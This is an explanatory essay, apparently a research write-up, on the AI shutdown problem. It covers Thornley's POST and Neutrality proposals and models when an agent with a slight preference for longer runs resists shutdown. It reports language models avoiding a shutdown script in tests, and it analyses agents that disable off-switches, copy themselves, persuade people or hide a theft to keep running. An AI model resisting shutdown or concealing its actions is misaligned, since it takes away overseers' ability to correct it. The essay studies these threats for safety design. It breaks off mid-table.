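# Does a slight preference for longer trajectories produce small or decisive resistance to shutdown?

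## Why an agent's view of its own running time matters for shutdown

The shutdown problem is a problem in the design of artificial agents, that is, AI systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. The people who build such an agent want it to do its job well, and they also want to be able to switch it off. These wishes pull against each other, because most jobs go better for an agent that is still running. Nate Soares and colleagues posed the problem in 2015, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley has since given it a form that much of the later work uses. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that

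- shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button;
- leaves the button alone, neither stopping people from pressing it nor provoking them to press it;
- pursues its goals competently the rest of the time.

Without the requirement that the agent be competent, the problem would be trivial, since a machine that does nothing doesn't resist shutdown. But some developer would then build a useful machine instead. The agent must also not provoke people into shutting it down, because an agent that prefers to be off could behave badly to get its way. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, omits this requirement, arguing that an agent about to do great harm might do well to encourage people to stop it. Thorstad also refers to a shutdown request instead of Thornley's button, which is only a convenience of the model.

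MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, does not model the possibility that people will turn it off and has no means of stopping them, so its preferences make no difference to whether they do. But an agent with web access, a text channel to people and some understanding of the wider world could disable its off-switch, copy itself to another server, or make promises and threats. It would also have a motive, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell put as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for human wishes, and that staying on can serve one of these while harming another.

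Some language models have appeared to resist shutdown in tests. In the test that Thorstad examines most closely, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the script and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. So the models may have been trying to finish their task, without any settled preference for running longer. The experiment does show that existing systems can behave this way.

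One solution would be to give the agent exactly the goals people have, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Another would be to train the agent to be averse to tampering with the button. But trainers can penalise only the tampering they notice, and the agent may learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training. Thornley's own proposal instead targets the agent's preferences about how long it runs.

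### Trajectories, lotteries and preferences

At each timestep, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. A *trajectory* is a whole sequence of these states and actions. For an agent that cares only about making paperclips, the stock example of a machine with the wrong goal, trajectories can be written as lists. In ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩, the agent makes 5 paperclips at timestep 1 and 4 at timestep 2, then shuts down at timestep 3. The *trajectory-length* is the number of timesteps before shutdown, which is 2 here. Never shutting down also counts as a length.

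A trajectory's length depends on when people shut the agent down, and damage to the agent does not shorten it. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024) gives the example of an agent crossing a road. If a car hits the agent at timestep 2 and someone presses the shutdown button at timestep 6, its trajectory is as long as if it had crossed safely and been shut down at timestep 6. An agent with no preference about when it is shut down can therefore still have good reason to wait for the traffic to pass.

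An agent seldom knows how long it will run, so it chooses between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories. One example is a 90% chance of ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and a 10% chance of ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

Thornley's later work defines *preference* by behaviour alone. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

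You can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Suppose someone offers you two identical envelopes, each holding three dollar bills. You have no preference, but if someone adds a fourth bill to either envelope, you will take that one. This is *indifference*, a lack of preference that any improvement or worsening of either option, however small, turns into a preference. Now suppose you are choosing between two very different flavours of ice cream. You may know everything about both and still prefer neither, and a little extra syrup on one need not change that. This is a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that survives at least some improvement or worsening of one option.

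Human gaps are probably limited in size. Thornley's other example is a choice between careers as an accountant and as a clown. A modest rise in one salary may leave you as undecided as before, but a large enough rise will not. The proposal needs gaps that no improvement can close. Thornley sees no reason why gaps should have a maximum size, and thinks experiments can test whether they do.

### The knife edge

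Economists and decision theorists usually assume that an agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Completeness makes neutrality about shutdown very fragile.

Suppose the paperclip-maker's designers have made it exactly indifferent between a short trajectory in which it produces 10 paperclips and a long one in which it produces 20. When two trajectories are the same length, it prefers the one with more paperclips, so it prefers a long trajectory with 21 to the long one with 20. Since it is indifferent between the long one with 20 and the short one with 10, it also prefers the long one with 21 to the short one with 10, and therefore favours staying on. By the same reasoning, it prefers to shut down early if the long trajectory yields 19, so it is neutral only when the long trajectory yields exactly 20.

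Thornley proves the general result for any agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and independent of which other options are available, and illustrates it with an example. An agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a trajectory that is either short or long. There are 6 possible short trajectories and 6 long ones, so there are 36 ways to pair a short one with a long one. Each short trajectory can tie with at most one long trajectory, because the agent never ties two long ones, so at most 6 pairs can be ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

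Thornley proves that such a preference leads to action in a simplified setting, where tampering has no downside for the agent and the agent cares only about what results from it. In that setting, an agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing. Thorstad replies that what an agent prefers in general can differ from what it prefers given a request. For example, a dog that has picked up something foul on a walk would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer a long run and still prefer to stop once somebody has asked. That is possible, but it requires a disposition to defer that holds in every situation that matters, including situations where the agent could prevent the request from being made. Thornley doubts that anyone can count on training to supply one.

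Tampering with shutdown will usually use up resources, but that doesn't remove the difficulty for an agent with complete preferences, even one that is exactly indifferent between a longer and a shorter trajectory. A useful agent must be at least a little patient, so in some case it would give up *e* paperclips at an early timestep to gain *k* times as many later. That is, it prefers ⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*, shutdown⟩ to ⟨*i*, *j*, shutdown⟩. Suppose it is also indifferent between ⟨*i*, *j*, shutdown⟩ and ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩, where shutdown comes one timestep earlier. It then prefers ⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*, shutdown⟩ to ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩, so it will accept fewer paperclips now in order to be running later. A parallel argument, starting from a trade the agent would refuse, shows that it will also give up paperclips to bring about shutdown.

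Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015 to add a correcting term to an agent's utility function that continually adjusts to keep the agent indifferent between running on and shutting down. The theorem does not apply to such an agent because its preferences vary with the options available to it. Thornley sees some promise in the idea, but Soares and colleagues found several ways in which these agents still fail to be safe to shut down.

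### POST and Neutrality

The other way to avoid relying on exact indifference is to give up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A paperclip-maker that satisfies POST prefers ⟨2, shutdown⟩ to ⟨1, shutdown⟩. It has no preference between ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩, or between ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and ⟨1, 1000, shutdown⟩. Improving the long trajectory no longer makes the agent prefer it, because the agent has a gap in its preferences rather than being indifferent.

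Offered a choice between certain outcomes, such an agent picks a length at random and then the best trajectory of that length. This would be bad if it meant picking at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. In practice, though, a competent agent will consider every length possible whatever it does. Thornley proves that, for choices of that kind, POST and some further conditions on sensible choice imply *Neutrality*. Under Neutrality, the agent never chooses one lottery over another to shift probability between trajectory-lengths if both lotteries leave the same lengths possible and the chosen one is worse at some length and better at none.

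In Thornley's example, people are about to shut down the paperclip-maker. It can allow this, or it can spend a paperclip's worth of effort at timestep 1 to make an early shutdown unlikely.

| Option | Shutdown at timestep 2 | Shutdown at timestep 3 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

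An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, since resisting gives 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing gives 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. If shutdown comes at timestep 2, allowing gives 1 paperclip and resisting gives none. If it comes at timestep 3, allowing gives 3 and resisting gives 2. Allowing is better in both cases, so the neutral agent always allows shutdown.

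Reasoning by columns can go badly wrong, as Thornley acknowledges with a case from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, you would rather have kept the $10. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely, and you would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windshield. The paperclip-maker's position differs only because it does not prefer ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ to ⟨1, shutdown⟩, and the whole case for its allowing shutdown depends on its lacking that preference.

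The proposal is meant to produce an agent that will not sacrifice anything to shut down earlier or later. If resisting shutdown always requires at least a small sacrifice, the agent should not resist. People can then turn it off and try again even if its other goals are wrong, as the paperclip-maker's are.

The promise applies to an agent that is exactly neutral, and training is unlikely to produce one. To train agents towards neutrality, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed DReST, a reward that falls when the agent keeps choosing the same trajectory-length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to language models. In the October 2026 update of that paper, all four models trained with DReST still gave something up to delay shutdown in most of their answers on the main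 test, though less often than models trained with an ordinary reward.

Suppose training leaves an agent with a slight preference for longer trajectories. One view is that the agent would resist shutdown only slightly. If it values running longer at a hundredth of a paperclip, it will give up at most a hundredth of a paperclip to do so, and most ways of resisting shutdown would require it to give up more than that.

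The other answer is that a slight preference is enough whenever the agent gives up little by resisting. A reader of Thornley's post asked about a highly persuasive model that can finish a sentence in two ways. Both are equally good for its task, but the second leaves the user a little more reluctant to press the shutdown button. Thornley replied that an agent satisfying POST would choose between the two at random, and so would not reliably delay shutdown. An agent with even a slight preference for running longer would choose the second wording every time.

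## What a slight preference for longer trajectories can mean

Under Thornley's behavioural definition, a preference has no strength, because the agent either picks the longer trajectory every time or it doesn't. "Slight" must therefore describe something else, such as how much the agent would give up for a longer trajectory or how often it picks one.

To see the differences, suppose people are about to shut down the paperclip-maker, which can make 5 paperclips at timestep 1. It could instead make 4 and use the remaining effort to resist, which would make a longer run almost certain. Allowing shutdown will very probably give ⟨5, shutdown⟩, and resisting ⟨4, 0, shutdown⟩. In a second case, resisting loses no paperclips and will very probably give ⟨5, 0, shutdown⟩. In either case, the agent makes no paperclips in the extra time, so if it resists, it isn't doing so to make more paperclips.

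| What the agent has | Gives up one paperclip to run longer? | Runs longer when it is free? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed premium of 0.01 paperclips for a longer run | No | Always |
| A premium of 0.001 paperclips for each extra timestep | Yes, if the delay is longer than about 1,000 timesteps and the agent doesn't discount the future | Always |
| A tie-breaker in favour of length | No | Always |
| A 55% tilt towards the longer option | The tilt alone doesn't settle it | 55% of the time |
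| A preference between some pairs of trajectories only | Depends on the pair | Depends on the pair |

### Premiums and tie-breakers

A fixed length premium is an extra value, here a hundredth of a paperclip, that the agent places on a longer trajectory, no matter how much longer it is. The agent will therefore give up at most a hundredth of a paperclip for a certain delay to shutdown, and less for an uncertain one.

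A premium on each extra timestep has no such ceiling. At 0.001 paperclips a step, ten extra steps are worth a hundredth of a paperclip, but 10,000 are worth 10, so the agent will readily give up one paperclip to get them. If a timestep is one second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours.

Discounting can restore the ceiling. Suppose the agent values each successive step at 0.99 times the one before. Then even an endless run of extra steps is worth only

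0.001 + 0.001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.99² + … = 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1 paperclips.

This agent never gives up a whole paperclip, however long the delay. So a test that offers an agent a few extra steps shows little about how much it would give up for a few thousand, unless the testers also know how it discounts.

Discounting rewards during training creates its own per-step incentive. In the cases studied, it favours shorter runs, and it affects how long a language model works on a task, not when people shut it down. *ProCredit* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, calls the effect a "length tax". Even a turn that doesn't change the state of the task delays every later reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, ten such turns reduce the value of a final reward by about 40%. Models trained with discounting used fewer turns and lost accuracy, mainly on medium and hard tasks, so a small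 per-step incentive was enough to reduce success at the task itself.

Discounting looks more like a tie-breaker in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where discounted models wrote shorter answers to maths problems and were on average as accurate as undiscounted ones. But the experimenters had first discarded every discount setting that lowered accuracy in training, then kept the one with the shortest answers, so the comparison leaves out the settings in which brevity reduced accuracy.

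If the preference for longer trajectories is only a tie-breaker, the agent considers length only when its options are otherwise equally good. It won't give up even a thousandth of a paperclip to run longer, but it will always run longer when it can do so without giving up any. Neutrality doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when one option is better than the other at some trajectory-length and worse at none, and a delay that loses no paperclips leaves the agent equally well off at every length. An agent could therefore pass every test of whether it gives up paperclips to delay shutdown, and still delay shutdown whenever it loses none by doing so.

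### Tilted choices and partial rankings

An agent that picks the longer trajectory 55% of the time sometimes picks the shorter one, so it has no preference on the behavioural definition. This slight tilt barely lowers the score that Cullen and colleagues use to judge their trained agents. The score is also called Neutrality, but it measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. Thorstad states it as the entropy of those choices, −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*), where Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent's trajectory has length *l*. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 55/45 split scores 0.993, and a 90/10 split still scores 0.47.

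How much the agent would give up for a longer trajectory is a separate question. Thornley grants in *The Shutdown Problem* that a neural network's choices are, in a sense, random only on the surface. The network computes a fixed set of numbers, and a final step turns these into probabilities and draws one option. The numbers can reflect a leaning toward one option, which the random draw partly hides.

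Suppose the final step is the usual softmax rule, under which the odds of picking an option grow exponentially with its score, and each paperclip adds 1 to the score. A 55% tilt then corresponds to a length premium of 0.2 paperclips. The agent would give up a whole paperclip to run longer about 31% of the time, but most of that is noise, since an agent with no tilt would do so 27% of the time. If each paperclip added 10 to the score, the same tilt would correspond to a premium of 0.02 paperclips, and the agent would give up a paperclip to run longer about once in 18,000 choices.

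For this reason, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* instead defines a lack of preference between two options as being unwilling to give up either to gain the other. By that definition, we can't tell whether the 55% agent has a preference until we see what it will give up. Thornley keeps the behavioural definition but agrees that the important question is whether an agent that chooses at random will also refuse to give anything up to get one option rather than the other.

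A reader of *The Shutdown Problem* described an agent that chooses its trajectory length perfectly at random but then fiercely resists interference. At the start of an episode it picks either a run of *N* steps or a run of *N* + 10. It then plans carefully for that length and will kill a person who threatens to upset the plan. Thornley called this a good point. He replied that trainers could detect the pattern, because the network's final layer shows at each timestep whether the agent is choosing at random, and that they could probably train against it.

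A preference can also be slight because it covers few cases. An agent might prefer never being shut down to any finite run, and have no other preference about length. It would not give up a paperclip for one more timestep, but it might give up a thousand for a chance of running forever. Tests that offered only finite runs would not detect this preference.

A preference for a longer trajectory over a shorter one rarely applies to only one pair of trajectories. Suppose the agent prefers ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩, which has 3 paperclips in total, to ⟨1, shutdown⟩. If its preferences are transitive, it also prefers every length-2 trajectory with more than 3 paperclips to every length-1 trajectory with at most 1 paperclip.

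Partial rankings might also develop as the agent acts. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid some bad sequences of choices by sticking to a plan, and its later choices may then look as if it had filled in the gaps. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, compares such an agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, you can predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer hay. Petersen also proves that, for agents that follow a particular planning rule, some sets of options remain unranked however many unforeseen choices the agents face. If no new options appear, these agents fill in no gaps.

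### How a gap absorbs a premium

Gaps in human preferences, such as between careers as an accountant and as a clown, close when one option improves enough. Thornley calls preferences with such gaps *locally* incomplete. Preferences that satisfy POST are *globally* incomplete, because no change to either trajectory closes the gap between trajectories of different lengths.

In a simple model, the agent has several scoring rules and prefers one option to another only when all the rules agree. Petersen cites a theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley that represents a broad class of agents with incomplete preferences in roughly this way. Suppose each rule counts the paperclips in a trajectory and adds a length premium *a* to the longer of two trajectories, with *a* ranging from −5 to 5 across the rules. The agent then prefers the longer trajectory only if it contains more than 5 extra paperclips,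 because it has to win even when the premium is −5. If it contains 3 extra paperclips, the rules disagree and the agent has no preference.

Adding a premium of 0.01 to every rule shifts the range of bonuses to −4.99 to 5.01, so the longer trajectory needs more than 4.99 extra paperclips instead of more than 5. The agent's preferences stay the same for nearly every pair of trajectories. For an agent with exact indifference and no gap, however, the same premium breaks every tie in favour of the longer trajectory.

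An agent that satisfies POST corresponds to a model in which *a* can be any number, positive or negative. Adding 0.01 to every number leaves the set of numbers unchanged, so the premium doesn't affect the agent's choices between definite trajectories, and neither would a premium of a million paperclips.

A small change in what the agent values therefore differs from a small change in how it compares lengths. If the gap is unlimited, no premium on longer runs will make the agent prefer one. Suppose imperfect training instead leaves the agent with a gap of limited width, so that *a* runs only from −5 to 5. This agent has no bias towards longer runs, and it behaves just like an agent that satisfies POST in any test where the longer run offers at most 5 extra paperclips. Yet it prefers ⟨1, 1000, shutdown⟩ to ⟨1, shutdown⟩, and would give up almost 995 paperclips to swap the short run for the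 long one. If the gap shrinks to nothing, so that *a* is always 0, the agent compares runs only by their total paperclips. It places no value on length itself, but it will resist shutdown whenever that raises the total enough. To find out whether a gap is limited, testers therefore have to vary how much the longer run offers and include very large amounts.

Unlimited gaps also have a drawback. Thorstad points out that an agent trained towards POST keeps choosing at random between a short route and a long one, even when the long route offers far more coins. There is no limit to how much it can lose. A gap of limited width would cap the loss, because the agent would choose the long route if it offered enough extra coins. For the same reason, though, the agent would start to resist shutdown in the cases where more time would most advance its goal.

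### From having no preference to refusing to pay

An agent with a gap between trajectories may still give something up for a longer run. Take the earlier choice in which allowing shutdown gives 1.2 expected paperclips and a 10% chance of the longer run, while resisting gives 1.8 and a 90% chance. Resisting scores higher under a rule that gives the longer run a bonus of 0, but allowing shutdown scores higher, by 1.1 to 0.9, if the bonus is −1. An agent that prefers an option only when all its rules agree has no preference here, so it will sometimes resist.

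Thornley fixes this problem with a further condition, *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*. He illustrates it with a shop that gives you a free ice cream and spins a wheel to choose among five flavours. You lack a preference between any two of them. For a dollar, the seller will bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice, though every flavour will remain possible. Thornley claims that you will always keep your dollar, even if you would owe it only when one particular flavour came up. He says this holds whether your lack of preference is indifference or a gap.

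In its exact form, the condition compares two lotteries, X and Y. Divide X into parts X₁, X₂, … and Y into the same number of parts Y₁, Y₂, …, with each part having a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The agent must prefer X to Y if

- it lacks a preference between any two parts of X;
- it prefers some part of X to the matching part of Y;
- for every other part, it either prefers X's part to Y's or is indifferent between them.

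X and Y may assign different probabilities to their parts, and that difference is the "shift". The shift is "costly" because at least one of Y's parts is worse than the corresponding part of X, and none is better.

Thornley gives two reasons to expect competent agents to satisfy the condition. First, it would be odd to spin the wheel on Monday, when you could choose a flavour, and then bribe the seller to influence the result on Tuesday, when you have to spin. Second, training will discourage wasteful bribes. If a coffee-fetching agent can take either of two identical cups, its user won't mind which it takes, so nobody needs to train it out of choosing at random. But if a barista hands out the cups at random and the agent pays a bribe to get the right-hand one, it is wasting the user's money. This second argument is weaker for shutdown, because training discourages payments that trainers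 notice and regard as waste, and an agent that pays to keep running may also be getting more work done.

The derivation of Neutrality from POST begins by dividing each lottery by trajectory-length, so that X₁ is what X gives if the run has the shortest possible length, X₂ is what it gives at the next length, and so on. Competent agents treat every length as possible, so all the probabilities are above 0. Neutrality concerns cases where, comparing parts of the same length, X is better than Y at some length and worse at none. The agent also has no preference between the different parts of X. This follows from POST and a principle called Negative Dominance, which says that an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some trajectory the first could yield to some trajectory the second could yield. The parts of X have different lengths, and POST rules out any such preference between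 their trajectories. The agent must then prefer X to Y, so it never accepts a worse result at some length, with no better result at another, merely to shift probability between lengths.

A slight preference for longer trajectories breaks the premise that the agent lacks a preference between any two parts of X. A lottery over 100 lengths has 4,950 pairs of lengths, and a preference within one pair is enough to break the premise. If the agent prefers what X gives at length 8 to what it gives at length 7, the condition no longer applies to X split by length. Because a competent agent treats every length as possible, that one preference could mean the proof covers none of its choices about shutdown.

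But the agent may still behave much as before, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for refusing to pay. If you value pistachio just ten cents more than the other flavours, the condition no longer requires you to turn down the seller's offer. You will still turn it down, because even a guarantee of pistachio would be worth only ten cents to you.

Part of the proof also remains valid. The condition allows any division of a lottery into parts, so lengths 7 and 8 can form a single part while every other length stays separate. If the agent has no other preferences about length, it lacks a preference between this combined part and the rest. Suppose resisting shutdown leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip at every length but doesn't change the odds of length 7 relative to length 8. Allowing shutdown is then better in every part, so the agent still doesn't resist. It might give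 up a paperclip only if doing so makes length 8 more likely relative to length 7 and it values that change at least as much as the paperclip.

This repair works when the agent has preferences between only a few pairs of trajectory lengths. An agent that values every extra timestep prefers each length to every shorter one, so any way of dividing the lengths leaves it with a preference between the parts. The condition therefore doesn't constrain that agent, and whether it resists shutdown depends on how much it gains from the extra time and how much it has to give up to get it.

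## When resisting shutdown is worth its cost

Suppose the paperclip-maker will run for either a short time or a longer one, and that it has a length premium of *v* paperclips for the longer run. If it allows shutdown, the chance of the short run is *p*. If it resists, that chance falls to *q*, but the effort costs it *c* paperclips however long it runs. To keep its ordinary goal out of the way for now, suppose it would make no paperclips in the extra time. If it makes *G* paperclips when it doesn't resist, then

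- allowing shutdown is worth *G* + (1 − *p*)*v*;
- resisting shutdown is worth *G* − *c* + (1 − *q*)*v*.

The difference is (*p* − *q*)*v* − *c*, so the agent resists when

probability shift × premium > cost,

where the probability shift, *p* − *q*, is the fall in the chance of early shutdown.

With a premium of 0.01 paperclips and a shift of 0.8, resisting is worth 0.008 paperclips to the agent, so it will give up a thousandth of a paperclip to resist but not a hundredth. Since a probability can't fall by more than 1, the agent never gives up more than its premium. The premium doesn't limit the shift, though. If giving up a thousandth of a paperclip is enough to lower the chance of early shutdown from 90% to 10%, the agent will give that up, and people will usually fail to shut it down early.

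Similarly, an air passenger who only slightly prefers window seats won't pay ten dollars for one. But if choosing a seat takes a single click, that passenger will sit by the window on almost every flight, just like someone who would have paid a hundred dollars.

Whether an agent resists shutdown depends on how many paperclips it must give up per unit of shift. An agent with a premium of 0.01 won't give up 0.001 paperclips for a shift of 0.05, because that is 0.02 paperclips per unit. It will give up 0.005 for a shift of 0.8, which is about 0.006 per unit. So it may reject a weak way of resisting that requires a small sacrifice and accept an effective one that requires a larger sacrifice.

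If the agent instead values each extra timestep, the benefit of resisting is the expected number of extra timesteps multiplied by the value of each. For example, if resisting raises the probability of a run that is 10,000 timesteps longer by 0.8, it adds 8,000 expected timesteps. At 0.001 paperclips per timestep, the agent would give up as many as 8 paperclips to resist.

### What the ordinary goal adds

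Most agents would also get something done in the extra time. If the longer run yields *g* more paperclips, the agent resists when the shift multiplied by (*v* + *g*) exceeds the cost of resisting. Usually *g* is much larger than a slight premium.

*The Shutdown Problem* describes an agent that wants to discover facts and places no value on running longer for its own sake. It doesn't care whether it shuts down after discovering 50 facts or runs for one more timestep and discovers nothing more, so its length premium is zero. But it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at timestep 2 to 50 facts at timestep 1. It therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, and will give up 50 facts at timestep 1 to avoid an early shutdown.

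A more patient agent would give up even more to resist shutdown. Thornley considers training agents to be impatient, but impatient agents are also less useful because they pass up good long-term investments. The plan works only if resisting always requires giving up more than the agent is willing to.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar threshold. A misaligned agent can confront people to remove the risk that they will shut it down, but confrontation isn't worthwhile above a critical cost, which depends on the probability of shutdown and on how much the agent discounts the future.

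How much an agent will give up to avoid shutdown depends heavily on how much it discounts the future. Suppose an agent makes one paperclip per timestep and faces a 1% chance of shutdown after each step, but can permanently remove that risk by giving up some paperclips once. If it values each step at 0.9 times the one before, its future is worth about 9.2 paperclips with the risk and 10 without it, so it will give up at most about 0.8. If it values each step at 0.99 times the one before, the figures are about 50 and 100, and it will give up at most about 50. An agent that also discounts by 0.99 but makes nothing, and values each step of running at 0.001 paperclips, will give up at most about 0.05.

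The paper's claim that the misaligned agent avoids shutdown "at virtually any cost" is true only if the agent's future rewards are very large compared with what it gives up by resisting. An agent whose only reason to keep running is a slight preference for longer trajectories loses much less by being shut down.

### Adding a premium to Thornley's example

In Thornley's example, a paperclip-maker that allows shutdown makes 1 paperclip in the shorter run or 3 in the longer one. If it resists, it makes 0 or 2 respectively, but the chance of the shorter run falls from 90% to 10%, so an agent that maximises expected paperclips resists.

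The threshold rule gives the same answer. The longer run yields 2 more paperclips, so a shift of 0.8 is worth 1.6, or 0.6 after subtracting the cost of 1. A length premium of 0.01 would raise this to 0.608, but the agent would resist without it. A slight premium matters only for an agent that would otherwise be neutral.

The neutral agent allows shutdown because that leaves it one paperclip better off at either length. But Neutrality doesn't determine what the agent chooses when each option is better at a different length. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can add $1 to the user's account now, or invest and add $3 at the next timestep if it is still running. Adding $1 now is better if shutdown comes before the next timestep, and investing is better if it comes later.

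For such cases Thornley derives a stronger condition called *Neutrality+*. The agent adds up what each option is worth at each trajectory-length, ignoring how likely each length is. Taking the money now gives $1 at either length, for a total of 2. Investing gives nothing at the shorter length and $3 at the longer one, for a total of 3, so the agent invests. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when people shut it down, although its beliefs about this may be accurate.

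This case adds a length premium to Thornley's example, which has none. Suppose training makes an agent average its results over the two lengths with equal weight, but also leaves it with a premium *v* for the longer run, which it multiplies by the real chance of that run.

| Option | Average paperclips over the two lengths | Chance of the longer run | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 2 | 10% | 2 + 0.1*v* |
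| Resist | 1 | 90% | 1 + 0.9*v* |

The agent resists only if 0.8*v* is greater than 1, so its premium *v* must exceed 1.25 paperclips. If the agent loses 0.001 paperclips by resisting instead of 1, the threshold falls to 0.00125. A premium of 0.01 is therefore 125 times too small in the first case but 8 times the threshold in the second.

The equal weights make no difference here, because the agent loses the same amount at both lengths. They would matter if it lost a paperclip only in the longer trajectory, since equal weights would make the average cost half a paperclip and the threshold 0.625.

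The result also depends on how the agent counts the premium. Suppose it treats a longer run as containing *v* extra paperclips, but still ignores how likely that run is. Allowing shutdown is then worth (1 + 3 + *v*)/2 and resisting is worth (0 + 2 + *v*)/2. The premium adds the same amount to both, so the agent allows shutdown however large *v* is. A premium leads to resistance only if the agent also cares about the probability of getting the longer run. Testers can tell these two agents apart only by offering choices that change that probability.

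Training might also leave an agent only partly neutral. Suppose its evaluation of each option is 99% neutral and 1% ordinary expected paperclips. In Thornley's example, where the longer run yields 2 more paperclips, this has the same effect as a length premium of 0.02, and the agent allows shutdown. If the longer run yielded 1,000 more paperclips, the equivalent premium would be 10, and the agent would give up as many as 8 paperclips to make the longer run more likely by 0.8. An agent with a flaw that looks slight in a test with small rewards may therefore give up a lot of reward to resist shutdown when the rewards are large.

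### Avoiding shutdown by behaving well

An agent can also make shutdown less likely by doing what people want, which Thornley doesn't count as resistance. In another of Thornley's examples, a money-making agent can work for $1 or steal $2. Working gives it a 99% chance of continuing to run and earning another $100, while stealing gives it only a 1% chance. A neutral agent steals, because stealing leaves it a dollar better off whether or not it keeps running.

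A length premium gives this agent a reason to work. The shift is 0.98 and working costs it a dollar, so it works if its premium is more than about $1.02. With a premium of one cent, it still steals.

Suppose the agent can hide the theft for a tenth of a cent, restoring its chance of continuing to run to 99%. An exactly neutral agent won't pay, and people will probably catch it. An agent with a one-cent premium will pay, because the extra chance of a longer run is worth almost a cent to it. So this premium is too small to stop the agent from stealing but large enough to make it hide the theft.

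This weakens one of Thornley's replies to the worry that neutral agents will be reckless. The reply is that people can shut down a reckless agent and retrain it, for instance so that it also cares about obeying the law. They can do that only if they notice what the agent did.

### Choosing how hard to resist

An agent can often choose how much effort to put into resisting, and its choice depends on how quickly the cost rises with the size of the shift. The costs below are illustrative.

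Suppose the agent can achieve a shift of at most 0.8, and a shift of *x* costs *kx*²/2 paperclips. The agent chooses *x* to maximize *vx* − *kx*²/2. Additional shift is worth *v* per unit and costs *kx* per unit, so the agent stops when the two are equal, at *x* = *v*/*k*, or at 0.8 if that comes first. The results below are for a premium of 0.01 and an initial 90% chance of early shutdown.

| *k* | Shift the agent chooses | Chance of early shutdown afterwards | Paperclips it gives up |
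|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 89% | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 80% | 0.0005 |
| 0.0125 | 0.8 | 10% | 0.004 |

The agent's premium is the same in all three rows, and the agent always gives up less than 0.005 paperclips. Its resistance hardly matters in the first row but usually prevents an early shutdown in the last. Someone who looked only at how much the agent was willing to give up would call all three cases slight.

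Better training could lower the premium without reducing resistance. In the first two rows of the table, halving the premium halves the shift. But if resistance is so easy that *k* is 0.001, the agent would choose the full 0.8 with any premium of at least 0.0008. Trainers could then cut the premium tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, and the agent would resist as much as before.

If each unit of shift requires giving up a fixed number of paperclips, the agent either doesn't resist shutdown at all or resists as much as it can. An agent with a premium of 0.01 doesn't resist when each unit requires 0.011 paperclips. At 0.009 per unit, it makes the whole shift of 0.8, giving up 0.0072 paperclips. A small fall in the number of paperclips required per unit, or a small rise in the premium, can therefore take the agent from no resistance to as much as it can manage.

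The effect is similar when the agent must give up a fixed number of paperclips to resist at all. Disabling an off-switch may be like this, if most of the effort goes into reaching the switch and a half-disabled switch is of little use. If disabling it completely gives a shift of 0.8, the agent does so whenever it has to give up less than 0.008 paperclips. Persuading people to leave the agent running may be more gradual, with each further argument adding less than the last.

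The cost of the first small step also matters. When the cost is *kx*²/2, a very small shift costs almost nothing, so any premium above zero produces some resistance. If each unit of shift costs an additional 0.02 paperclips, an agent with a premium of 0.01 does not resist, however slowly the rest of the cost rises. An agent with a premium of 0.03 still resists, and if *k* is 0.1 it chooses a shift of 0.1. Raising the cost of the first step is therefore a better way to stop slight resistance altogether than raising the cost of later steps.

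Thornley considers a case in which an exactly neutral agent may resist but has reason to do so feebly. The agent takes surviving after it has resisted as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects to make many paperclips if that happens. Its options are:

| Option | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Chance of late shutdown |
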